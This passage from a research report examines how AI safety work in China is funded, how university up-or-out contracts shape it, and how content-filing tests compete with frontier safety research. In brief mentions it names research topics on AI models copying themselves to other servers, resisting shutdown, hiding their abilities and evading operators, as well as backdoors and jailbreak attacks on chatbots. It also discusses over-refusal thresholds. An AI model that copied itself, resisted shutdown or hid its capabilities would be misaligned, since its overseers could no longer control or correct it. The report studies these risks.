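The grant would not cover an attempt to fix the fault. If retraining the model takes 512 processors for a week, one attempt costs about 1.3 million yuan at the same price, more than two and a half times the grant. Small grants can therefore support many tests of open-weight models but few experiments that change how a large model learns. They also provide little job security. A researcher whose salary depends on this one would have to look for another job within two years.

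### National programmes and state laboratories

The national science and technology programmes fund much larger projects. In June 2026 the office that runs the state's major project on "new generation" AI opened its first public call for proposals of the year. The notice, which ScienceNet republished, sets out who may compete, and the topics are listed in an annex.

A project must meet every target in its chosen research direction. Most projects may have up to five sub-projects and ten participating institutions. The leader needs a doctorate or a senior professional title and must work on the project for at least six months a year. Experts who helped write the call cannot apply. The office reviews progress at set points and uses the results to decide on further support, which favours work with targets that reviewers can check on schedule. For example, a team can deliver a test for self-copying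 on time, but it cannot promise a method that stops all models from copying themselves.

Universities, research institutes and companies may apply if they have independent legal status and were registered in mainland China before 30 May 2025. Certain institutions in Hong Kong and Macau are also eligible. Applicants need a recommendation from a body such as a ministry's science department or a provincial science office. Tsinghua's new hub belongs to a university that easily meets these conditions, but a safety nonprofit founded by graduates in the summer of 2026 would have registered too late to apply.

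Another rule makes safety research compete directly with capability research. Someone who already leads a project in one of the national major programmes, or in the key research and development programme, cannot lead a new one in this programme. Leaders and core members may generally take part in no more than two such projects at a time, including any they have applied for. A professor who leads a safety project therefore cannot lead one on more powerful models until the safety project ends, and more funding for the safety project would not change that.

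State laboratories avoid some of these difficulties because they have standing staff and hardware. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a programme for safe and trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an. It co-authored roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database. Nick Corvino writes in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* that safety competes with everything else for resources inside the large state-backed bodies. The laboratory's directors can assign staff and computing time to safety work without waiting for a national funding call, but they can also reassign both when a new model is due.

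### City governments

The main AI cities fund safety research through institutes and local programmes, under policies meant mainly to speed up AI development. Beijing's 2023 policy on large models was an early example, and Shanghai and Guangdong province followed. According to Sixth Tone, some local measures call for research into aligning human-level AI with people's intentions, and Beijing's policy also called for AI safety benchmarks.

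Provincial AI policies cover safety topics that national grants barely fund. Concordia AI found provisions on early warning, alignment and pre-release supervision in the provincial policies it compared for its 2024 report, but it listed no funding amounts for them. A city can meet a commitment to "promote alignment" by founding a fifty-person laboratory or by adding a session to a conference. Concordia considers the policies important mainly because Beijing often lets localities try out measures before adopting them nationally.

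City funding can outlast a grant if it creates an institute with permanent posts. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, for example, can keep working on a question after a project ends. But such funding depends on one government's continued interest, and no one has published a total for what all the cities spend.

The state can find large sums for AI. *Full Stack* (2025), an analysis by the American think tank RAND, describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups. More recently, Leia Wang wrote in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the government had committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over eighteen months. The state hopes to recover these investments, whereas it does not get research grants back, so comparing the two directly exaggerates the gap. An investment fund could buy shares in a company that sells safety tests to hospitals,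 but it would have little reason to pay for a study of how future models might hide their abilities, because nobody would buy the study.

### Company budgets

Companies choose their own safety research topics, within government rules, and their managers can change the budget at any time. They disclose little about that budget. In December 2023 Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president of the financial technology company Ant Group, said that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on "ethics construction". He added that the company had invested people and computing power in risk assessment and defence.

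Concordia AI could not verify the figure, but found partial support for it in an international standard for testing the security of language models, whose lead authors were all Ant employees. The standard focused on defence against adversarial attacks. It shows that Ant had people working on model security, but not how many, or whether any of them studied loss of control.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has since created a new safety department, which Concordia AI covered in October 2026. A department is better evidence of commitment than a speech, because it has managers who will defend its budget. How much it matters for frontier safety depends on how many of its staff test for severe risks rather than keep the company's products within content rules.

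### Donations and fees

Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year. *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan Data, reports that Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan ($21 billion) in money and goods from all donors in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan went to scientific research. EconoTimes notes that the research category does not identify AI safety. To match Corvino's lower figure, Chinese donors would have to give AI safety about 12% of what they gave to science.

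Companies gave 77% of Chinese donations that year and individuals 22%, while in the United States individuals gave 67%. This matters for unusual causes because one rich person can decide that AI is dangerous and fund research on it, whereas a company has to consider how officials and shareholders will see the gift. Most Chinese donations go to established causes, with health and education together receiving 62%. Corvino also heard that donors worry about corruption, a concern that dates back to charity scandals such as the Guo Meimei case in 2011.

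Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion. Corvino thinks one or two of them could fund a sizable safety research field. He attributes the lack of such donors largely to rules that steer giving towards causes the state already approves. Foreign donors face separate legal limits.

A safety organisation can instead earn money from consulting. Concordia AI reported in 2024 that it had no government funding and had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It disclosed the fees as a possible conflict of interest. Such fees give an organisation some independence from the state, but clients choose what they pay for and can stop paying when a contract ends.

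### Proposals for a fixed share

In late 2023 several prominent figures proposed that AI developers reserve a minimum share of their resources for safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, suggested 10% of capital. Lee Kai-Fu, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, suggested at least a fifth of researchers. A group of Chinese and foreign scientists that included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, asked both companies and governments to reserve a third of their AI research and development funding.

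The idea had been almost absent from Chinese discussion until then, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*, and its supporters remained a small but influential group. Their figures are hard to compare because each refers to a different resource. For example, a company might spend 1 billion yuan a year on AI research, with 300 million paying for 300 researchers and the rest going to computing power and other costs.

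| Proposal | What the company would set aside | Share of the research budget |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of capital, taken here as the research budget | 100 million yuan | 10% |
| A fifth of researchers | 60 people, costing 60 million yuan | 6% |
| A third of research funding | About 333 million yuan | 33% |

Lee's fifth costs less than Zhang's tenth in this example because a rule about staff requires no computing power. The company could assign 60 people to safety but give them too few processors to test its largest model. Under a rule about money, it could charge processors to the safety budget but use them mainly to train its next product.

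Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model AI law that would give developers tax credits for research or equipment related to "safety governance". But an ordinary tax credit helps only companies that owe tax. Wang reports that investors keep funding AI companies with no clear path to profit, and these companies would gain nothing unless the state paid out the credit in cash. University departments that pay no tax on their research would also need other support.

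### What would count as safety spending

A minimum share or a tax credit requires someone to decide which work counts as safety research. Because *anquan* is such a broad term, that decision would largely determine what the policy supports.

Suppose the company above accurately reports that 60 of its 300 researchers work on safety. Forty-five improve filters for prohibited content, twelve defend its systems against hackers and three test whether models resist shutdown. The company meets Lee's target of a fifth, although only 1% of its researchers work on loss of control. A company of the same size with 30 safety researchers, all working on loss of control, would reach only half the target.

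Counting fees for regulatory paperwork as AI safety spending creates a larger distortion. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 companies on the government's list of approved AI services and describes a market of vendors that help with registration. If each company had paid a vendor 50,000 yuan, a figure made up for illustration, the total would be 300 million yuan. That is more than ten times the 25.6 million yuan in the NSFC table, which includes one China Unicom project. Adding the two would put the country's AI safety spending at about 326 million yuan, with over 90% of it spent on filing.

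Excluding all content work would not solve the problem, because some methods serve several purposes. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, both to make chatbots more helpful and to stop them from giving dangerous instructions. Zhipu published a paper on its use of the method, but Concordia AI found that the company mainly wanted its models to follow users' intentions and avoid harmful or controversial content. Spending on that project could reasonably count as safety, compliance or product development.

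A workable rule would classify safety spending by evidence of the task rather than by the name of the department. Companies could report what they spend on content compliance, on misuse such as cyberattacks, and on loss of control, with shared projects listed separately. They would also have to report the computing power used for each. An auditor could then ask what a team had tested and whether anyone had changed a model as a result. This would prevent companies from counting a filing fee as research on shutdown. It would take more work than checking a single percentage, and companies would still have some freedom in how they described a project.

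### Whether money is the main bottleneck

Corvino argues that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of money and jobs rather than ideology. He met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on safety full-time but found few jobs outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. He writes that independent safety work has "basically no money".

The strongest evidence against a general funding shortage is the growth in research. Concordia AI's monthly count of papers rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, nearly four times the level of early 2024. There was no known large fund dedicated to frontier safety during this growth, so salaried professors and enrolled students evidently found ways to do the work without one.

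This does not show that money is unimportant, because the state paid for many of the papers through university salaries, general grants and the budget of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Tsinghua team's figures also suggest how small sums could produce many papers. Testing an open-weight model needs little computing power, so it costs little when someone else pays the researchers. The number of such papers can rise quickly while retraining experiments and permanent jobs remain scarce, and a count of papers would not show that scarcity.

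Corvino's claim is therefore more convincing for independent organisations than for the whole field. Of the 28 key research groups that Concordia AI identified in 2026, 20 were at universities. This could be because groups outside established institutions cannot pay their staff, or because the law makes such groups hard to found. Corvino's own account supports the legal explanation, since he describes a country with plenty of private wealth and rules that discourage the wealthy from spending it on causes like AI safety. Independent organisations lack money partly because of legal restrictions on them or their donors.

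A grant programme open to new independent groups would help to show whether they are held back by a lack of money or by the rules on registration and sponsorship. If capable groups applied and grew, a lack of money had been holding them back. If no group could register or find an official sponsor, more funding would change little until the rules changed. The national AI programme cannot provide this test because its conditions exclude new organisations before reviewers read their proposals.

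More money through the present channels would mostly expand research that officials have already recognised. Corvino values independent groups because they can spend years on questions that neither the government nor the leading companies consider important. Alignment was such a question when he became interested in it in 2019, and the NSFC listed it only several years later. If the foundation made its three calls ten times larger without changing their research directions, China would have far more research on data poisoning, alignment and the fairness of synthetic speech. A researcher with a strange idea about how future models might fail would still have to present it as work on one of those subjects or pursue it unpaid.

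## What academic careers reward

University salaries support the work behind many of China's frontier safety papers. To keep her job, a young researcher at a leading Chinese university may have to win a contract renewal after three years and a promotion after six, so she chooses her research topics partly by what those reviews will count.

### How universities hire and promote

Lin Jianhua (林建华, 2021), a former president of Peking University, described in the newspaper Wenhui Daily how a vacant post is filled. The department sets up a search group, which invites selected applicants to give one or two research talks and a talk on teaching. The department's academic committee and dean make a recommendation, a university committee decides, and the president signs. Lin called hiring one of a university's most important tasks, because a tenured scholar will affect the institution for decades.

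New university teachers usually sign fixed-term contracts under an "up or out" (非升即走) system. If they are not promoted in time, the university can dismiss, demote or transfer them. Chinese universities took the idea from American tenure and have experimented with it since the 1990s. The central government endorsed a mix of pre-tenure and tenured appointments in January 2018, according to *中国教育科研参考* (China Association of Higher Education, 2021). Southeast University in Nanjing gave its lecturers two three-year terms ("3+3") to become associate professors, according to *高教动态* (Central University of Finance and Economics, 2019).

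Contracts set targets mainly for research. *'Up-or-out' rule ebbs at universities* (Zou, 2025) names papers and grants as the usual targets. *Academic Personnel System Reforms in China* (Li, 2024) adds awards and talent titles, which are honours from state programmes that bring money and status. In computer science, the value of a paper depends on where it appears, and many departments use a China Computer Federation list that sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. Age matters too, since the NSFC's entry-level grant for young scientists has long been closed to men over 35 and women over 40. Sixth Tone's *Up or Out* (2024) followed Du Yueqin, a 35-year-old who had just over a year left to publish in top journals, win grants and teach courses.

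The most prestigious universities often offer the least job security. The Central University of Finance and Economics digest describes a biologist who had just returned from the United States and had to choose between a permanent lectureship at a provincial university and a higher-ranking post on an up-or-out contract at an elite one. A friend who had taken such a post described herself as physically and mentally exhausted.

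Some universities also hire far more people than they intend to keep. Song Yuzheng's (宋宇铮) *披上预聘制外衣的“非升即走”如何扭曲高校人才体制？* (2021) reports criticism that these universities call their system a tenure track without providing the conditions of one. Junior academics told Times Higher Education that targets keep rising (*‘Up-or-out’ culture heaps pressure on China’s junior academics*, 2024). One scholar at Huaqiao University said she had failed her assessment despite writing a 200,000-word book.

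Lin defended the system in August 2021, two months after a killing at Fudan University that the media linked to an unrenewed three-year contract. He argued that a personnel system should be judged mainly by whether the scholars who stay are excellent. That test is reasonable in an established field, where reviewers agree on what excellent work looks like, but less useful for a new subject such as loss of control, where a committee may not recognise good work.

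### The campaign against counting papers

Under national policy, universities should not judge scholars solely by papers, titles, degrees, awards and projects. The policy is meant to reduce the burden on young researchers and encourage long-term work. Cai Zhenhua, an associate professor of public administration at Xiangtan University, said it fits a recent retreat from up-or-out contracts. In August 2025 the Ocean University of China said it would not apply the up-or-out rule to certain recruits, and several less prominent institutions have made similar promises.

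The Ocean University exemption covers "high-level talent", who become professors with permanent posts on arrival and so need protection least. Cai also thinks universities are dropping the rule partly to attract applicants, which they can do without changing how they judge research. Liang, a new engineering teacher in Jiangxi province, works at a university that never had the rule. He still finds competition intense, because young teachers lack the resources and experience to win projects and publish.

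Tongji University in Shanghai, by contrast, announced in July 2026 that it would review staff without tenure every three years and fully assess tenured staff every six, with an interim review after three. Staff who fail could face pay cuts, demotion or dismissal, according to Times Higher Education's *‘An earthquake in Chinese academia’* (2026), which describes the change as the abolition of tenure. Chau (2026), in *If China ends tenure, will its research excellence suffer?*, writes more cautiously that long-term appointments still exist but offer much less security. She links the reform to the Ministry of Education's drive since 2016 to base appointments and promotions on performance.

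Universities therefore have instructions to rely less on counting papers and more on assessing the work. But a committee that must review every professor every three years needs evidence it can read quickly, and lists of papers are the easiest to compare. Futao Huang of Hiroshima University warned that Tongji's reform could encourage short-term publishing, depending on its criteria, which the university had not yet confirmed. A Chinese scholar elsewhere doubted that the policy would outlast Tongji's current president.

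All of this evidence is announcements and opinions. None of it measures whether promotion committees now reward different research, or is specifically about AI safety researchers.

### Fu Jie's account and later testimony

Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was working on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions internally. He told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he had not found adequate funding, especially from industry. He said many researchers did safety work out of self-motivation or by volunteering their own time.

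Fu had seen awareness of AI safety rise "noticeably" among Chinese researchers in the previous year. He said they now needed funding and opportunities for advancement, because "people naturally need to know that doing this research won't hold their careers back". His own work did not "necessarily guarantee a reward career-wise". He expected some of these problems to fade as more intelligent models made the danger feel tangible.

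This is one person's testimony, and it describes both a lack of resources and a lack of reward. Fu did not say how he would have divided his time if he had had enough money. He was also a visiting scholar in Hong Kong, outside the mainland contract system. His account is good evidence that a researcher who cared about safety could still find it risky to specialise in, but weaker evidence that up-or-out contracts were the cause.

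Corvino's account in ChinaTalk suggests that the career problem continued after the early shortage of papers ended. In October 2026 he still saw no "well-trodden path" into the field. He calls AI safety work "more of a hobby" in China and says others expect graduates who care about it to get a "real" job eventually. He was mostly describing graduates looking for full-time jobs, whereas Fu was already an academic. Neither man based his account on a survey.

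Established scientists have different incentives. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds it plausible that some experts comment or publish on AI safety largely to join a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries". This status would reward safety work, but mainly for people who already have a reputation. Senior scientists' interest in safety also does not guarantee support for junior researchers. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but his academy has not produced much safety research. By contrast, Shanghai AI Laboratory, under Zhou Bowen, has one of the country's largest and best AI safety groups. A young researcher's prospects may therefore depend on which director she works for.

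### How much Chinese researchers publish

Early observers outside the field's institutions disagreed about how much serious AI safety research China had. In 2022 optimists pointed to a 2021 paper on the risks of human-level AI, whose authors included scientists who advised the government. The paper was weak evidence of serious research, since *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes it as rambling and often unclear. In 2023 a sceptic on an English-language forum said China had no such field, and counted only one group doing technical alignment work, which its founder funded personally. That count was far too low unless alignment research is defined very narrowly.

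Concordia AI listed 13 relevant research groups in October 2023. For its spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* removed five groups with too few relevant publications, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, which left 11. The number fell because a stricter definition required each group to have at least one researcher among the last two or three authors on three or more frontier safety papers. In computer science, those positions usually belong to the people who supervised the work.

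The number of papers rose over the same period. It averaged six a month between April and October 2023, less than half the rate in the spring 2024 report. By 2026 the list of key groups had grown to 28, and the 57 papers in April that year were about nine and a half times the 2023 average. The Cognitive Revolution describes a rise of more than tenfold, but from a lower starting point of "a couple of papers a month in 2023".

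Concordia counts preprints as well as published papers, so a paper can enter the database before it passes peer review. Chinese authors must have contributed substantially to the paper. It must also concern large models or AI for scientific research, which excludes many safety studies of smaller models. The database therefore shows the field's growth better than its full size.

This growth shows that university careers do not prevent frontier safety research, though they could still reduce the amount of it. Without a comparison to the growth of Chinese AI research as a whole, it is unclear from the counts whether safety has become a more attractive choice or has grown along with the rest of the field.

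### Quick papers and slow questions

Career incentives may affect what kind of safety research academics do more than how much they do. A performance review that counts papers would favour benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and papers on attacking a model or defending it against a known attack. It would discourage studies that take years, produce no clear result or mainly help officials write rules.

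Suppose an assistant professor joins the Tsinghua team on a six-year contract. Her department expects four class A papers, and the review takes up the final year, so she has five years for research. These numbers are invented.

She could run quick projects, such as testing which models copy themselves to another server. Each takes six months and has a 60% chance of producing a class A paper. Or she could study whether training that stops self-copying still works after developers retrain the model for other tasks. This takes three years and has a 50% chance of producing two papers. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and no class A venue will publish it. She has time for ten quick projects, or for the slow study and four quick ones.

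| Plan | Chance of meeting a target of four papers | Chance if the target rises to six | Chance with a target of four, if the slow study always counts as two papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quick projects | 95% | 63% | 95% |
| One slow study and four quick projects | 48% | 6% | 82% |

If the slow study succeeds, she needs at least two papers from the four quick projects to reach the target of four, and her chance of that is 82%. If it fails, all four quick projects must succeed, and her chance of that is 13%. The average is 48%, about half her chance of keeping the job with quick projects alone.

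The quick plan also produces more safety papers, an average of six against 3.4 for the slow plan. A database would record her as a productive safety researcher, although nobody had found out whether the training lasts. If the department credited the study as two papers regardless of its result, her chance with the slow plan would rise to 82%, leaving her with a much smaller risk.

She could postpone the slow study until she has tenure. But under rules like Tongji's, she would face an interim review after three years, just as the study ended. If it had failed, she would have nothing to show for it.

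#### What the topics show

Many papers in the spring 2024 report fit this pattern. Researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in AI agents that shop online. A Tsinghua group and the company RealAI used images to attack Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, and the same group built a team of chatbots to attack multi-agent systems. Shanghai AI Laboratory published SALAD-Bench, with more than 200 questions on topics including biological harm and cyberattacks.

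Researchers responded just as quickly when the agent OpenClaw spread in early 2026. Tsinghua and Ant Group published a security framework for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an audit tool. According to Concordia AI, a team from CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. This was useful work on a product people were already running, so a project's speed doesn't reliably indicate its value.

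Other papers fit the hypothesis less well. Alignment was the most common research direction in 2024. Yang Yaodong, a professor at Peking University, published work on how a weaker system might correct a stronger one, a problem that matters most for AI more capable than people. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that papers on superalignment appeared in early 2025. A later issue covered work measuring the risk of agents copying themselves. University careers evidently leave room for research on loss of control.

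A paper's topic does not show how long the work took, however. An alignment paper can report years of work, or a small change to a standard training method that took one summer. A paper on self-copying can be a quick benchmark, as in the assistant professor's case. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director presents SafeWork-R1 as part of a move towards AI that is safe by design, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found that its training does not obviously differ from standard methods. Researchers can earn credit for both safety and ordinary model-building with the same paper.

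Interpretability often requires patient work on the inside of a model, but the amount of it may not be a better test of academic incentives. Concordia found relatively little in 2024, partly, it says, because its database leaves out research on small models, which much interpretability work uses. By 2026 the subject was prominent enough to appear in the subtitle of Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

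The data are weakest on negative results and policy studies. Databases of papers omit failed projects that were never published, and Concordia's count covers only technical research. The claim that career rules discourage such work is inferred from the incentives in the contracts rather than from an observed shortage.

#### The same pressures abroad

American universities invented up-or-out contracts, and an assistant professor in California could face the same pressure to publish as one in Beijing, so that pressure cannot by itself explain a difference between the two countries. Sixth Tone also found that Chinese safety research in early 2024 concentrated on existing models rather than future ones, and described a similar focus in the United States and Europe.

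Chau cites a 2026 study of what happens when universities keep reviewing finance professors after they get tenure. The professors produced 21% more working papers, and several measures of research quality stayed the same or improved, which counts against the view that more assessment leads to worse research. But universities with such reviews later hired assistant professors with weaker research records, and active researchers became more likely to leave. The study covered finance, where a typical project may fit regular reviews better than a three-year experiment on retraining would.

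China differs more clearly in having few independent safety groups where researchers could work instead of at a university. A larger share of its safety researchers therefore work under the same publishing pressure, which can narrow the field more than it does elsewhere.

Tongji's reform offers a way to test whether contracts shape the length of the studies researchers choose. If tenured researchers there move from long studies to short ones after the reviews begin, while similar researchers at other Shanghai universities do not, the contracts are shaping the work. If both groups choose the same mix of long and short studies, the more likely cause is the speed of the field, the available money or the researchers' own interests.

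### Industry jobs and the lack of a discipline

Companies compete with universities for the same people. A student who has learned to find faults in a language model can also help build one, and a company can offer higher pay without a six-year wait for job security. Corvino observes that worrying about AI can be a very well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington or London. In China, the well-paid jobs for people with these skills are mostly in making models more capable. There is little public evidence on how many safety researchers have taken such jobs, so the loss to the field is plausible but hard to measure.

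Moving to industry does not always end a person's safety research. ByteDance's Responsible AI team was one of the 11 key groups in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed the team's paper on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model) among the best safety papers of 2023. People also move in the other direction. Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM and then led AI research at the online retailer JD.com before running Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, has a post at Tsinghua and is also chief scientist at RealAI, which sells technology for protecting AI systems. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that this gives him a commercial reason to emphasise security.

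Safety researchers who stay at universities have no recognised discipline of their own. A discipline supplies job advertisements, journals and reviewers who know the important questions. The key groups in Concordia's 2024 report included laboratories for language processing, computer vision and AI security. Computer vision specialists assess a safety researcher in their department for promotion, so it is prudent for her to write papers they will recognise as good work in their field.

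Even Concordia had to use measures from neighbouring fields to judge the groups' quality. It checked whether their leading authors had been nominated for best-paper awards at nine machine learning conferences, or appeared in a Stanford list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their subfields. Eight of the 11 groups had someone who met at least one of these criteria. Concordia took this as a sign that their future safety work would be good, but acknowledged that the measures were incomplete and out of date.

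The result also suggests that people who had already succeeded elsewhere were leading much of the safety research. The method exaggerates this because it looks for senior authors, who have had more time to win awards. Still, a professor with a best-paper award can risk spending three years on an uncertain question about loss of control, while her student, who will soon need a first contract, has more reason to work on a benchmark.

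## Content rules and the work of complying with them

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must test it for forbidden content, regardless of what else its safety staff would like to study. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services impose this duty. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central regulators issued the measures on 10 July 2023, after publishing a draft for comment that April, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

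Under Article 17 of the Measures, providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public.

### How a model gets approval

The fullest account of the procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it between April and June 2024. The lawyers described two parallel filings. The first, algorithm registration, dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality. The second applies only to generative AI and is much harder.

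For the second filing, the company submits a security self-assessment, a service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts so officials or their contractors can question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

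Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, as they would for a licence. The interviews support Sheehan. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again, but this may take some companies a long time. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. It publishes only successful filings, so the number of companies that gave up is unknown.

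Nick Corvino posed as a student founder and asked compliance vendors how long a filing takes. ChinaTalk reports that a review usually lasts two to five months, and that a company that has to start again could wait a year. An app built directly on a model that has already completed its filing will probably need only a simpler registration, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* by AppInChina, a firm that deals in such registrations. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* warns that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially those that have many users or generate illegal content.

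### What the national standard tests

TC260's content standard of November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how developers should assess their models and divides 31 risks into five categories. The standard is recommended and has no legal force of its own, but regulators use it in filings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

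| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, spreading harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy, endangering someone's health | 20 |
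| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the question bank must contain at least 2,000. The developer chooses the topics of the other 870 and must update the bank every month. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software checks at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

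A separate test covers refusals. The developer draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

Suppose a start-up tests its chatbot three times and retrains it after each failure. The results here are invented.

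| Test | Required | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 931 | 924 | 928 |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 945 | 940 | 942 |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | At least 285 of 300 | 291 | 281 | 287 |
| Refusals of permitted questions | At most 15 of 300 | 24 | 9 | 13 |
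| Result | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first version of the chatbot is too cautious and refuses 24 harmless questions. Retraining makes it too permissive, and only the third version meets all four thresholds. Even that version might not satisfy the authorities. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft, that provincial regulators often want higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommended a refusal rate of at least 97%, or 291 of the 300 forbidden questions.

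The thresholds apply to totals rather than to each risk. A bank of 500 forbidden questions needs only 20 on any one political risk, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass. Regulators could catch such a gap when they question the model themselves.

None of these tests would show whether the start-up's model copies itself to another server. The standard does require some work that matters for severe risks, since developers must look for backdoors, monitor inputs for attacks and add protections where a service supports critical infrastructure. An assessor could also count instructions for a weapon as content that endangers national security. But the standard's list of risks does not include a model's ability to help design a pathogen, break into a network or evade its operators. Bit Wise noted that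 the draft scored single answers and did not require developers to try to trick the model. The final version still bases its pass rates on question banks.

### Research and internal use

The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research and development, or applications that companies and institutions use without offering them to the public. The Tsinghua team can therefore download an open-weight model and run its self-copying experiment without filing anything. A company can train a model and let its own engineers use it for months before it has to file. It is less clear whether the Measures cover products sold only to businesses, since some people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials had asked for filings on these too.

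On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. Concordia AI reports that the draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit" and that the final text dropped this condition.

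The effect on safety research depends on details that were still missing in the spring. CAICT and another standards institute planned to write guidance on assessing risks and running the committees. With clear criteria, a committee could approve the self-copying experiment in a week if the server has no outside connection, but without them it could delay the experiment for months because nobody wants to be responsible for approving a project about AI escaping control.

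### The crowding-out argument

Companies may do little frontier safety work because content compliance uses up the resources for it. On this view, a company must pass content tests before it can launch a product, while tests for severe risks are voluntary, so it assigns its few safety staff and limited spare computing power to the compulsory work first. Content tests measure little about dangerous capabilities, so the company learns almost nothing about severe risks from them.

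Published texts confirm the legal duty and the content of the tests, but the evidence that resources are scarce comes mainly from interviews. Several of the developers who found the rules burdensome told Graylin and colleagues that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. These developers were also arguing against American restrictions on chips, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) made a related claim, that companies spend time and computing power on political guardrails instead of making their models faster and more useful. By that account, compliance takes resources from capability research, and safety research might not have received them anyway.

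The direct costs look small for a large developer. Vendors quoted Corvino between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan for help with a generative AI filing. The higher figure would rent 512 processors for about ten hours at the price assumed earlier for the university grant, 15 yuan per processor per hour. Running the tests costs even less. Corvino cites a report of companies using as many as 70,000 questions. If a model takes ten seconds per answer and handles 20 questions at once, the sixteen processors in the grant example would finish in under ten hours, for about 2,300 yuan. Corvino concluded that the money and time "probably barely register" for the major laboratories.

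Staff time is the larger cost, and nobody has published figures for it. Developers must filter all their training data, have a person review every label used for safety training, and update their keyword lists every week. They also need procedures for repeating their internal assessment after each important upgrade. According to Bit Wise, big companies probably have whole teams devoted to content control.

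Companies may outsource some of this work. The South China Morning Post opinion article *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown* argued that the main companies had long dealt with censorship on search engines and social media, and that many were outsourcing compliance to contractors they had used before. Bit Wise heard in 2024 that almost no company paid an outside agency to run the standard's tests. Both accounts can be right if contractors handle the filtering and developers test their own models.

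The argument also assumes that a company would move staff freed from content work to frontier safety. Suppose a company has ten safety engineers, eight of them working on content, and the government abolishes the content rules. Managers could assign the eight to testing whether models can copy themselves, or to improving the next product. Graylin found that laboratories treat safety as compliance, which makes product work more likely. The content rules also burden small start-ups most, many of which adapt existing models and would be unlikely to study severe risks anyway.

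Content rules may have helped some work on frontier AI safety by creating a market for testing. According to ChinaTalk, Zhipu has publicly said that it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before release. RealAI, which helps companies with filings, also offers work on loss-of-control scenarios. These examples suggest that the same vendors can sell both content compliance services and frontier safety testing, but they do not show how thorough the tests are.

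The rules probably have a greater effect on companies' incentives. A successful filing lets a company launch, and in many cities it is a condition for research subsidies or cheaper computing power. Testing whether a model can copy itself brings neither benefit. Adding a test for frontier risks to the filing would change this, but abolishing the content tests would not.

### Extending the rules to severe risks

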